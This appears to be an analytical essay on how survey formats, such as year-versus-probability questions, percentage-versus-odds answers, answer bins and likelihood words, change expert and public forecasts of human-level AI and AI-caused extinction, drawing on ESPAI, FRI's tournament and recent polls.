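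(Adamczewski's recalculation puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because respondents disagree strongly. On FAOL by 2100, many respondents' curves are near 0% and many others are near 100%. The curves near zero keep the mean below 80% for centuries. The median doesn't depend on how low those curves are and jumps once a majority is confident, so it makes the group look surer than it is. The mean is the better choice for a decision-maker who gives every respondent equal weight. Adamczewski chose the median partly for mathematical convenience and reports "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

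Adamczewski merged the HLMI and FAOL forecasts because readers otherwise pick one. Among the first twenty articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for either milestone. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. This selective reporting is a real problem, but the merged date, 2073, is useful only if the two questions are about the same event, because otherwise it isn't a forecast of any particular event.

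The reanalysis also leaves the two answer formats merged, but it shows the disagreement much better than a single date can. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. Some of that spread comes from the formats and the choice of milestone rather than from differences in what people believe.

### Every task or every occupation

Full automation of labor (FAOL) sets the same standard for occupations that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sets for tasks. Because an occupation consists of tasks, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, and it could arrive sooner if some tasks belong to no occupation. Yet respondents in all three surveys put FAOL decades later than HLMI.

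| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

(Grace and colleagues give 2136 instead of 2138 in their text.)

The size of the disagreement also depends on the answer format. In 2016, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group put HLMI 40 years away and FAOL 90 years away. In the fixed-years group, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, a thousandfold difference.

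Only the HLMI question includes the instruction to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", as AI Impacts words it. The HLMI forecast is therefore conditional, while the FAOL forecast also has to allow for wars and other catastrophes that stop research. But the condition can't explain much of the gap. Let q be the chance that science avoids major disruption until 2047. If it does, HLMI has a 50% chance by then, and FAOL should be at least as likely, so the unconditional chance of FAOL by 2047 should be at least 0.5 × q. The FAOL forecast doesn't reach 20% until 2051, so q would have to be below 0.4, which means respondents would have to see more than a 60% chance of a major disruption to science within 24 years.

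The questions that came before FAOL are a more likely explanation. Respondents first said when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached FAOL, which can't arrive before the hardest occupation can be automated. The HLMI group hadn't been asked to think of the hardest task. In 2016 the median answers were 100 years for the last occupation and 90 years for all occupations.

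Grace and colleagues suggest that people may instead picture two different events. When the team tested the questions, it seemed possible that some people thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have taken FAOL to mean that employers actually replace their workers, although both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

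Physical work is probably not the main reason. When respondents in 2023 named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", followed by the sciences. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI research to be automated in 50 years, ten years after HLMI, and AI research requires little manual skill. Even a single task can get a later forecast than all tasks together. The 2023 forecast was 27 years for solving a long-unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and 24 years for HLMI.

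All of this fits the idea that people give later dates when they think about something specific and difficult, though confusion between feasibility and adoption could also add to the gap. AI Impacts could test whether the occupation questions cause the later date by asking a random part of the FAOL group about full automation before the questions about particular occupations. If that group's date were close to the HLMI date, asking about occupations first would be the cause of the gap.

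Treating the questions as describing two different events doesn't make the numbers reliable either. The HLMI definition includes "every task", so respondents who left out physical tasks were answering an easier question than the one asked. Their date of 2047 would be too early for HLMI as AI Impacts defines it.

### Two formats that agree only in the middle

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both formats to ask when AI will be able to experience the world from its own point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pain. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers from the list that Grace and colleagues had compiled.

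In the fixed-years format, the median researcher gave a 1% chance that such a system already existed, a 25% chance that one would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median years were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. The public gave 5%, 30% and 60% in the fixed-years format, and 2030, 2050 and 2075 in the fixed-probabilities format.

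The team fitted curves to the answers and found no significant difference between the formats' 50% dates (p = .88). This seems to contradict the ESPAI result, but the average curves differ a great deal on either side of the 50% point.

| Chance of AI with subjective experience by | Fixed years | Fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 4% |
| 2034 | 36% | 26% |
| 2050 | 49% | 52% |
| 2100 | 66% | 77% |
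| 2200 | 76% | 90% |

The test compared the curves at about 50%, the only point where they cross. They still give quite different probabilities for 2034 and 2100.

Here, the fixed-years answers are more consistent with another estimate from the survey. Researchers also estimated the chance that AI will never have subjective experience, and their mean answer was 29%. That leaves at most a 71% chance that it will at some future date, but the fixed-probabilities curve is at 77% in 2100. The fixed-years curve is at 66% in 2100. It exceeds 71% only at later dates, for which researchers gave no probabilities and the values come from curve fitting.

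As Dreksler and colleagues point out, respondents in the fixed-probabilities format couldn't select "never", which may have made their dates too early. Someone who thinks the chance will never exceed 60% can't accurately say when it will reach 90%. The team also dropped any year of 9999 or later before fitting the curves, which excluded huge numbers that people typed to mean "never". ESPAI accepts "never" as an answer, but asking for a number of years doesn't encourage that response.

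Partition dependence would produce a flatter curve in the fixed-years format, because a drift toward 50% makes low probabilities too high and high ones too low. The fixed-probabilities format may instead make the curve too steep, because overconfidence would put the 10% year and the 90% year too close together. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that people were overconfident when they had to produce a range for an unknown quantity. The overconfidence almost vanished when people were given a range and judged how likely it was to contain the quantity.

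Both effects would make the curves cross, as they do for subjective experience. They don't explain ESPAI's results for HLMI, where the fixed-years answers imply later dates even at low probabilities. In 2023, respondents asked when HLMI would be 10% likely gave a median of 5 years, while those asked how likely it was within 10 years gave a median of only 10%. A drift toward 50% would have raised that 10-year probability. Perhaps asking when HLMI will be 90% likely makes people take its arrival for granted, which would bring all three dates forward, but the published results don't test this.

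### Which format is more accurate

Grace and colleagues say they do not know which format is more accurate and give the two equal weight. Laboratory research offers some help because experimenters can check the answers. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) had people either find the value that matched a fixed probability, shown on a wheel, or judge the probability of a fixed value. The second method corresponds to the fixed-years format.

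Asking for probabilities at fixed values had a "slight but consistent" advantage. People's probabilities were more often in a possible order, and their estimates were more accurate and more precise. The method was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it. This is a weak reason to favor the fixed-years format, because a small advantage in a laboratory may not carry over to a technology that nobody has seen. Abbas and colleagues also had people make a series of comparisons, while ESPAI asks respondents to type three numbers.

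It would be better to score the two ESPAI formats on milestones that AI has since reached or missed. Levermore tried this with the 32 narrow tasks from the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song, but could score only the fixed-probabilities answers. The earliest date in the fixed-years format was ten years ahead, in 2026.

By Levermore's count, researchers had expected about 9 of the tasks to be feasible by early 2023, and 10 were. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Levermore also calculated that their score would have been worse if they had forecast a different wait for every milestone: 0.27 if the waits were longer by a factor of 1.5, and 0.29 if they were shorter by the same factor. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the same survey at about the same time and judged the researchers'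 view of progress "just right".

Later dates would thus have made the forecasts worse, which seems to count against the fixed-years format. But the score is rough. Levermore scored the researchers' median answers and used the lower probability when the scoring date fell between two of them. It was also often unclear whether AI had reached a milestone, and Levermore's 90% range for the number reached was 7 to 15. For example, Asterisk wrote that AI had started writing high school essays in 2022, while Levermore counted the essay milestone, which requires high grades, as not yet met.

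In 2016, the median estimate of AI's chance of being able to produce a top-forty song within ten years was 50% in the fixed-probabilities format and 27.5% in the fixed-years format. That period ended in the summer of 2026, so the two estimates can now be compared directly with the outcome. If a judge decides that AI could do this by 2026, the squared errors are 0.25 for the fixed-probabilities format and 0.53 for the fixed-years format. If not, they are 0.25 and 0.08.

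AI has advanced quickly since 2023, so the format with the earlier dates would probably be more accurate on many of the tasks. That would be weaker evidence for the format than it seems, because the overall pace of AI progress determines whether early or late dates look accurate on nearly all the tasks at once. To learn which format draws out people's knowledge better, researchers would also need questions from fields that did not all speed up together.

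### The effect on a risk estimate with a deadline

Suppose Dana and Erik agree that if HLMI arrives by a given deadline, it would bring a 10% chance of extinction by that deadline, and that AI poses no risk without HLMI. Each person's estimate of the risk by the deadline is then 10% of their probability that HLMI will have arrived by then. They disagree only about when HLMI will arrive, and they might not disagree about that if they had been asked in the same format.

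| Deadline | HLMI by then, Dana | HLMI by then, Erik | Risk, Dana | Risk, Erik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 24% | 13% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 20 years | 50% | 27% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| 100 years | 99% | 87% | 9.9% | 8.7% |

With a deadline of ten or twenty years, the choice of format nearly doubles the estimated risk. Over a century it makes little difference, because both curves are near their maximum by then. An estimate for "this decade" therefore depends much more on the format than an answer to ESPAI's question about extinction within 100 years does.

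The choice of milestone can distort the estimate more than the answer format does. In 2023, the median answer in the fixed-years format was a 2% chance of FAOL within 20 years. Multiplying that by the same 10% chance of extinction gives a risk of 0.2%, compared with Dana's 5%. An analyst could get either figure from the same survey.

Asking directly for the risk by a certain year avoids this multiplication, but respondents still need some idea of when the technology will arrive. An analyst who builds a short-term estimate from survey dates should calculate it separately for each format and publish both results. For the next ten or twenty years, the higher estimate is about twice the lower one, and using only the combined date of 2047 hides that difference.

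## Percentages versus one-in-X odds for extinction

The format people use for a small probability can change a risk estimate far more than whether they are asked for a year or a probability. When FRI asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. FRI then showed the same people examples of rare events and asked for odds, and the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

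FRI ran this experiment alongside the XPT, its tournament on existential risk, where experts and superforecasters answered in percentages. If their answers were as sensitive to the answer format as the public's, the tournament's figures would mean very little.

### The tournament and its forecasts

FRI's *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports the forecasts of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other risks. The forecasting ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Each person first made forecasts in private. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams, then in mixed teams. At the end, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their numbers at every stage and had to explain them in writing.

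The main AI question was whether AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by a given year. Unlike ESPAI's direct questions, it left out disempowerment.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
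| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from natural causes by 2100 | about 0.004% | 0.004% |

(All figures are medians. The AI rows give the answers of AI experts only.)

FRI could pay for accuracy on short-run questions once the answers were known. For dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes as a challenge to predict other forecasters' judgments. Participants gave their own forecasts and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who guessed best scored highest. This method rewards people for understanding views they don't share, but it can't expose errors that everyone shares, which may include a habit of picking familiar percentages.

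The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also offered prizes for persuasive explanations, but few participants changed their minds. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, says the AI experts' estimate fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still eight times as high. A commenter on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been an unusual group.

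The tournament had no question about AI-caused extinction that assumed advanced AI, but FRI asked 78 superforecasters and about 23 experts several such questions in a survey afterwards.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, nothing assumed | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
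| Extinction by 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

(The first row gives the tournament forecasts of the people who also took the later survey. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that can cheaply replace all human labor or transform the economy as much. Transformative AI meant a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%.)

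FRI reports that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction risk when they assumed AGI, but the follow-up question asked for "the probability of human extinction" without specifying AI as the cause. The medians assuming AGI were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same as the tournament medians for extinction from any cause. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, but if they read the question literally, assuming AGI may have made no difference to their estimates.

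### The same people, asked twice

FRI recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and asked them about the same risks as the tournament participants. Their medians were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a similar result from a separate survey of 395 Americans, with medians of 1%, 5% and 20% for extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years. The last two numbers are roughly consistent, since a 5% risk per century comes to about 23% over five centuries.

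In the follow-up, FRI first gave people ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Respondents then estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 by filling in the X in "1-in-X". The median was 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

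To compare the two versions, write the percentages as odds:

- Any cause: 5% is 1 in 20, and 15,000,000 / 20 = 750,000.
- AI: 2% is 1 in 50, and 30,000,000 / 50 = 600,000.

With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1-in-15-million chance means about 530.

The ratio of the medians may exaggerate how much individuals changed their answers. Suppose 51% of people say 5% and the other 49% say one in a billion. If two in a hundred people switch from the first answer to the second, the median falls from 5% to one in a billion, even though 98% of people kept the same answer. Karger says that people changed their beliefs "a lot", so a few people switching probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The same people answered both versions, so FRI could settle this by publishing the typical change per person.

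The second answer, 1 in 15 million, is hard to believe as a total, even though people gave it after learning what small probabilities look like. A total must be at least as large as each of its parts, and experts and superforecasters agreed on about 1 in 25,000 for natural causes alone, which is 600 times as high. Ord's estimate for asteroids, one of the best-understood natural risks, is also higher, at about 1 in a million over a century.

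### What the odds and the examples could each do

The follow-up changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the drop could come from either.

People who type a percentage tend to choose a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. When they give one-in-X odds, adding a zero to X makes the probability ten times smaller, and people readily think of phrases like "one in a million". The commenter who started the dispute over this experiment also thought that 0.1% feels like a low estimate of extinction risk, while 1 in 1,000 feels like a high one. If so, someone who wants to express "very unlikely" as odds would need an X much larger than 1,000.

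Some laboratory evidence supports this. In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, Pighin and colleagues (2011) found that a medical risk seemed larger when written as "1 in X", such as 1 in 200, than as an equal ratio with bigger numbers, such as 5 in 1,000. However, Denes-Raj and colleagues found the reverse for other events. People judged them less likely at 1 in 20 than at 10 in 200. Both experiments tested how people react to a ratio that someone else supplied, and neither result makes a 750,000-fold effect plausible.

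In the percentage format, the public's median estimate for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. The format alone didn't stop them from going below 1%, so their answer of 1 in 50 for 2100 was not simply the lowest they knew how to give. The examples are therefore more likely to have caused most of the drop.

Examples of known odds can make people's estimates more accurate. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct answer of about 1 in 50,000. This is a single anecdote, but the estimate rose, so listing rare events doesn't always lower people's answers.

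Examples can also suggest an answer. The median of 1 in 15 million is just below the 1-in-10-million chance of a newborn becoming president. When FRI later removed the rarest examples from the list, Karger says, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. They seem to have meant only that extinction was less likely than any of the examples, in which case the number they gave depended on where the list ended.

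The kind of example may also affect estimates. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* suggests that mock jurors take the possibility of a coincidental DNA match more seriously when they can easily imagine other people who would match. Lightning deaths and presidents are easy to picture because there have been many of them, so human extinction might seem less likely next to them than it does on its own.

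A third difference was that everybody answered in percentages first. Asking them again with a list of rare events could have made them think their first answers were too high.

A clean experiment would randomly assign people to four groups, none of whom had answered before:

| | No examples | Rare events as examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Group 1 | Group 2, with lightning at 0.0003% |
| 1 in X | Group 3 | Group 4, with lightning at 1 in 300,000 |

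Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show the effect of the odds, and comparing groups 1 and 2 the effect of the examples. Group 4 would show whether the two together have a larger effect than their separate effects added up. A second commenter on FRI's announcement proposed a shorter version that compares rare examples in percentages with common ones in odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. That would show which effect is stronger, but it couldn't measure either one separately. Giving some groups a list that ends at 1 in 10,000 would also help show whether their answers stop there too.

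Research on everyday hazards suggests that the answer scale and comparison risks both affect estimates. In three experiments, psychologists had people estimate unlikely hazards on different numerical scales, including "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected the estimates. Showing people comparison risks did not reduce that effect, but it did reduce gross overestimates of rare events.

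### Would experts' estimates fall too?

The first commenter worried mainly about the experts' answers. People who see a percentage sign may think only of numbers from 1 to 99, and the commenter asked whether a median AI expert who says 2% might have said 1 in 50,000 in a different format. FRI also gave participants information that listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, which could also have steered their answers.

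An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the format probably affected tournament participants less than the public, because most experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters should be more fluent with probabilities. The commenter agreed that the effect was probably smaller for participants but did not think this settled much. If the odds format lowered the experts' answers by four orders of magnitude instead of six, their 3% estimate would still become about 1 in 330,000.

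The argument about existing views is weaker than it looks. An expert who has discussed AI risk in percentages for years may have a firm number that came from the format in the first place. The one about fluency has exceptions. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 XPT forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 were exactly zero, and that six of those seven came from superforecasters. Zero means that no evidence could ever change the forecaster's mind. Grilo supposes that they meant "astronomically low", which is probably right, but then they rounded in exactly the range where the format is supposed to matter. (The 1-in-X format rules out this answer because no value of X gives zero.)

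The tournament's other answers are much better evidence for the employee's conclusion. AI experts put extinction from AI at 0.02% by 2030 and 3% by 2100, so they were willing to use small percentages but chose a larger one for the later date. Participants also had to forecast extinction from natural causes, which gave them a rare event to compare with AI. The experts' median for AI was 750 times their median for natural causes. The non-zero forecasts for AI also varied too widely to have come from people who had trouble thinking below 1%. Grilo gives these forecasts as annual risks. Converted to the whole period, the middle 90% range from about one in a million to 37%.

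The list of earlier estimates can't be the whole explanation either, because the superforecasters also saw it and ended at 0.38%. It may even have lowered some people's answers. One participant who answered 22% suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the most pessimistic respectable estimate and hadn't wanted to exceed it.

This evidence doesn't show what experts would say after reading about lightning and presidents. FRI hadn't tested that when Rodriguez and Harris published the interview in September 2024.

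### Grace's defense of the 5%

In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, answered the same objection in the AI Impacts FAQ. ESPAI's median answer to most of its extinction questions was 5%, which would mean little if respondents wrote 5% when they believed the chance was something like 0.0001%. Grace gave four reasons to doubt that they did.

Rounding to whole numbers doesn't explain why members of the public gave 5% as a percentage and then 1 in 15 million as odds, because someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%. A number like 5% may instead be a polite way of saying "unlikely". Karger describes an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%.

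Grace notes that rounding a tiny number up to 1% hardly affects the mean. Even if 30% of respondents wrote 1% but meant zero, correcting their answers would lower the mean by only 0.3 percentage points.

Grace's second reason is that many respondents answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those were also attempts to write a minuscule number. These respondents probably didn't mean a minuscule number, but the 50% answers may not be estimates at all. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, argued that people often answer 50% to mean "fifty-fifty", as a way of saying that they don't know. If a tenth of the people who answered ESPAI's AI-advances question did this, leaving them out would lower the mean from 16.2% to (16.2 − 0.1 × 50) / 0.9, or about 12.4%.

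Removing the tenth of respondents who answered 50% would probably leave the median at 5%. The new median would be the current 45th percentile, which Grace says is also 5% for the direct extinction questions. "Don't know" answers are therefore a reason to distrust the mean more than the median.

The third reason, and the strongest of the four, is that researchers had seen the huge drop only once, and that answers prompted by rare events might be less reliable than ordinary ones. FRI's own follow-up supports this, because answers that change depending on where a list ends are hardly a better measure of belief. No independent replication seems to have appeared since, with experts or with the public.

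Finally, Grace argues that if examples of rare events corrected people's estimates, those who had thought longer about AI would have come across such examples and lowered theirs. In ESPAI, they gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. But reading about AI doesn't teach people the odds of a lightning strike, and people who worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The XPT is a fairer test because it followed the same group for months. The AI experts' median fell in that time, but only by half.

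Grace is probably right that ESPAI's 5% doesn't come from respondents who really believed something like 0.0001%. It is less clear that respondents could tell 5% from 1% or 0.5%, and the four arguments provide little evidence that they could.

### Testing formats on risks with known answers

Woloshin and colleagues (2000), in *A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance*, tested a scale from 0% to 100% with a drawing of a magnifying glass over the part below 1%. The enlarged part lets people mark very small chances without typing a string of zeros, and it includes no example probabilities, such as the chance of being struck by lightning. People could still infer from it that small answers are expected, since any answer options can carry hints.

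For causes of death with good statistics, researchers can check which format leads to the most accurate estimates. Karger described an experiment of this kind, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, in which some formats produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. The experiment had only a few hundred participants at the time, and Karger didn't know if the result would hold up.

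A format that works for estimating the risk from bee stings might fail for extinction, because people have no past cases to count. It would still be a better starting point than a format chosen out of habit. Meanwhile, ESPAI could give a random subset of its respondents the 1-in-X format without examples. If a thousand AI researchers answering in that format gave a median near 1 in 20 (5%), the percentage format would no longer be a likely source of distortion.

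## Bins, likelihood words and open-ended questions

Survey writers can offer a list of ranges or phrases instead of asking for a percentage. The list makes the question easier, but it can also influence the answer. In March 2026, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used seven ranges to poll the audience at a Harvard book talk. Soares gave the talk, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote.

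They started from ESPAI's AI-advances question and added an instruction, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives in full: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Respondents then chose one of these bins:

| Range | Label | Counted in the mean as |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
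| 5–20% | unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | more likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | near certain | 97.5% |

About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both before and after the event. The median answer moved from the 40–60% bin to the 60–80% bin, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) stayed in the same bin, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with 9 going up and none going down. Among the 10 self-described experts, 2 went down and none went up.

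The same people answered the same question about an hour apart, so neither the bins nor the added assumption can explain the rise. The arguments may have persuaded people, or some may have felt pressure to give a higher answer after the talk. Anonymity would have reduced that pressure.

### Why the audience started at 50%

The comparison with ESPAI, where the median was 5%, is much harder to interpret because, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, the audience, the added assumption, the bins and the date all differed. Other results suggest roughly how much each difference could contribute to the gap in estimates.

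The audience was unusual. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When asked with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in a 2023 poll, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey. Bins and added assumptions don't affect this comparison, so the gap comes from who was asked and when.

But differences in who was asked and when probably don't explain everything. A month earlier, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security had given a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. It would be odd if visitors to a book talk were twice as worried as people who lead the field of AI safety. The summit's question had a deadline and no instruction about companies proceeding unimpeded, so the wording plausibly explains part of the difference.

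The instruction to assume that companies proceed unimpeded makes the Harvard answers conditional estimates. Someone who answers 50% under that assumption could have an unconditional estimate of 5% only if they gave the assumption a 10% chance or less. Few people in March 2026 can have been that sure that outsiders would step in. If the same person gave the assumption a 60% chance and put the risk at 20% otherwise, their unconditional estimate would be 38%. The assumption could therefore easily account for a difference of 10 or 15 points, but hardly for one of 45.

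A group spread evenly over all seven bins would have a mean of exactly 50%, almost the same as the audience's 50.5%. People weren't choosing at random, because then only about one in seven would have picked the same bin again after the event, and 61% did. But we can't tell from the mean alone whether the audience was worried or had no idea, and only 17% of respondents were very or completely confident in their first answer.

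The labels could also have raised the answers. Many people would describe extinction from AI as "possible but unlikely", and anyone who chose an answer by that label would have picked 20–40%. An AI researcher who typed 5% into ESPAI's blank box might well have described the risk with the same phrase.

### What the lowest bin hides

At the bottom of the scale, very different beliefs end up in the same bin.

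| Belief | As odds | Expected deaths among 8 billion people | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 80 million | 2.5% |
| 4% | 1 in 25 | 320 million | 2.5% |

Someone whose estimate fell from 4% to 0.01% during the talk, a 400-fold drop, would count as unchanged, while someone who went from 19% to 21% would count as having moved up by 17.5 points. The superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT, whose median estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% and 3%, would mostly have shared the lowest bin, which would have hidden their disagreement.

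The wide bottom bin distorts the mean only slightly. Even if everyone in it believed the chance was zero, counting them as 2.5% would raise the mean by less than 2.5 points. The bin's width matters far more to someone deciding whether a risk is closer to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 25, because both fall inside it.

### Scales as information about what is normal

The range of a scale can change answers even when people are reporting their own behavior. In *Response Scales*, Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985) asked people in Germany how much television they watched each day. One group's scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other's ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". With the low scale, 16.2% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% with the high scale.

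Psychologists call this a range effect. Respondents assume that the researchers know roughly how much television people watch and have built the scale around it, so they take the middle options to be average and place themselves a little above or below them. People who had used the low scale also said television played a larger part in their leisure time, which supports this explanation, presumably because they had ticked a box near the top and concluded that they watched more than others.

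People may rely on the scale even more when estimating the risk of extinction than when reporting how much television they watch, because they have no memories of extinction to consult. The middle option on the Harvard scale is about 50%, and five of the seven options start at 20% or higher. A person who felt slightly less worried than average would probably choose 20–40%.

Suppose the options had been under 0.01%, 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–5%, 5–20% and above 20%. The same person might choose 0.1–1%. This scale isn't neutral either, because it suggests that sensible people give small answers. But it shares the boundaries at 5% and 20% with the Harvard scale, so if half of an audience received each scale, the organizers could directly compare how many people answered above 5%. Partition dependence also predicts lower answers with the second scale, so the experiment couldn't separate its effect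 from the effect of suggesting that small answers are sensible.

### What people mean by "likely"

When a scale uses only words, respondents supply their own numbers. In 1951, an American intelligence report called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to produce the report, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

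Budescu and Wallsten (1985), in *Consistency in Interpretation of Probabilistic Phrases*, had people rank phrases that express probability on several occasions. Individuals were fairly consistent over time, but they differed from one another, sometimes even about which of two phrases meant the higher probability. A person's choice of words therefore tells us something about their belief, but a poll's totals are harder to interpret because respondents use the same words differently.

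Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) found that people read words such as "likely" as higher numbers when the event was common. "Likely" might mean 70% for a shower of rain, while "somewhat likely" might mean 10% for extinction.

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) used likelihood words in a poll of American adults in October 2025. According to Android Central, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 64% thought the same about AI becoming able to do any intellectual task a human can. If everyone answered both questions, at least 25% called both statements likely. They may have expected AI to match humans but never surpass them. It seems more probable that many of them use "somewhat likely" for anything they wouldn't rule out. Android Central nevertheless treated "somewhat likely" answers as predictions, running its report under a headline about most Americans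 thinking that AI will destroy humanity one day.

The same poll included a split-ballot experiment about the demolition of the White House's East Wing. Half the respondents read a sentence of praise by President Trump before answering, and approval was 26% in both halves. A pollster could just as easily have half of a sample answer in words how likely AI is to destroy humanity, and the other half answer in numbers.

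Adding a condition makes likelihood words even harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, found that half of Americans thought significant harm to humanity was "very likely" if companies develop advanced AI without proper safeguards. Someone who believes good safeguards are coming could choose "very likely" and still expect no harm. "Significant harm" also covers far more than extinction, and "proper" almost implies that developing AI without the safeguards would be dangerous.

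In September 2026, Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". "Almost certain" describes a probability, but "significant" and "moderate" can also describe how much a risk matters. A patient might call a 1% chance of dying in surgery significant, and a respondent might say the same of a 1% chance of human extinction, which is surely worse.

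The median respondent in that poll chose "moderate", which could mean 2% or 40%. The 17% who chose "almost certain" are a little easier to interpret, because if the phrase means at least 90%, they alone would bring the average probability to at least 15%. Some of them may have used the phrase to express alarm, and asking them for a number as a follow-up would have shown how many.

### Concern is not probability

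Other polls ask how concerned people are. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The 73% total is higher than the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk in the Politico poll two weeks earlier, but the polls asked different questions, so the difference doesn't show that public worry grew.

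A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* pointed out that a similar YouGov question about the end of the human race was ambiguous. Respondents may report how worried they are, given how likely they think it is, or how bad it would be if it happened. Under the second interpretation, even someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion would naturally answer "very concerned". The phrase "could potentially threaten" adds to the problem, because the statement would be true even if the threat never materialized.

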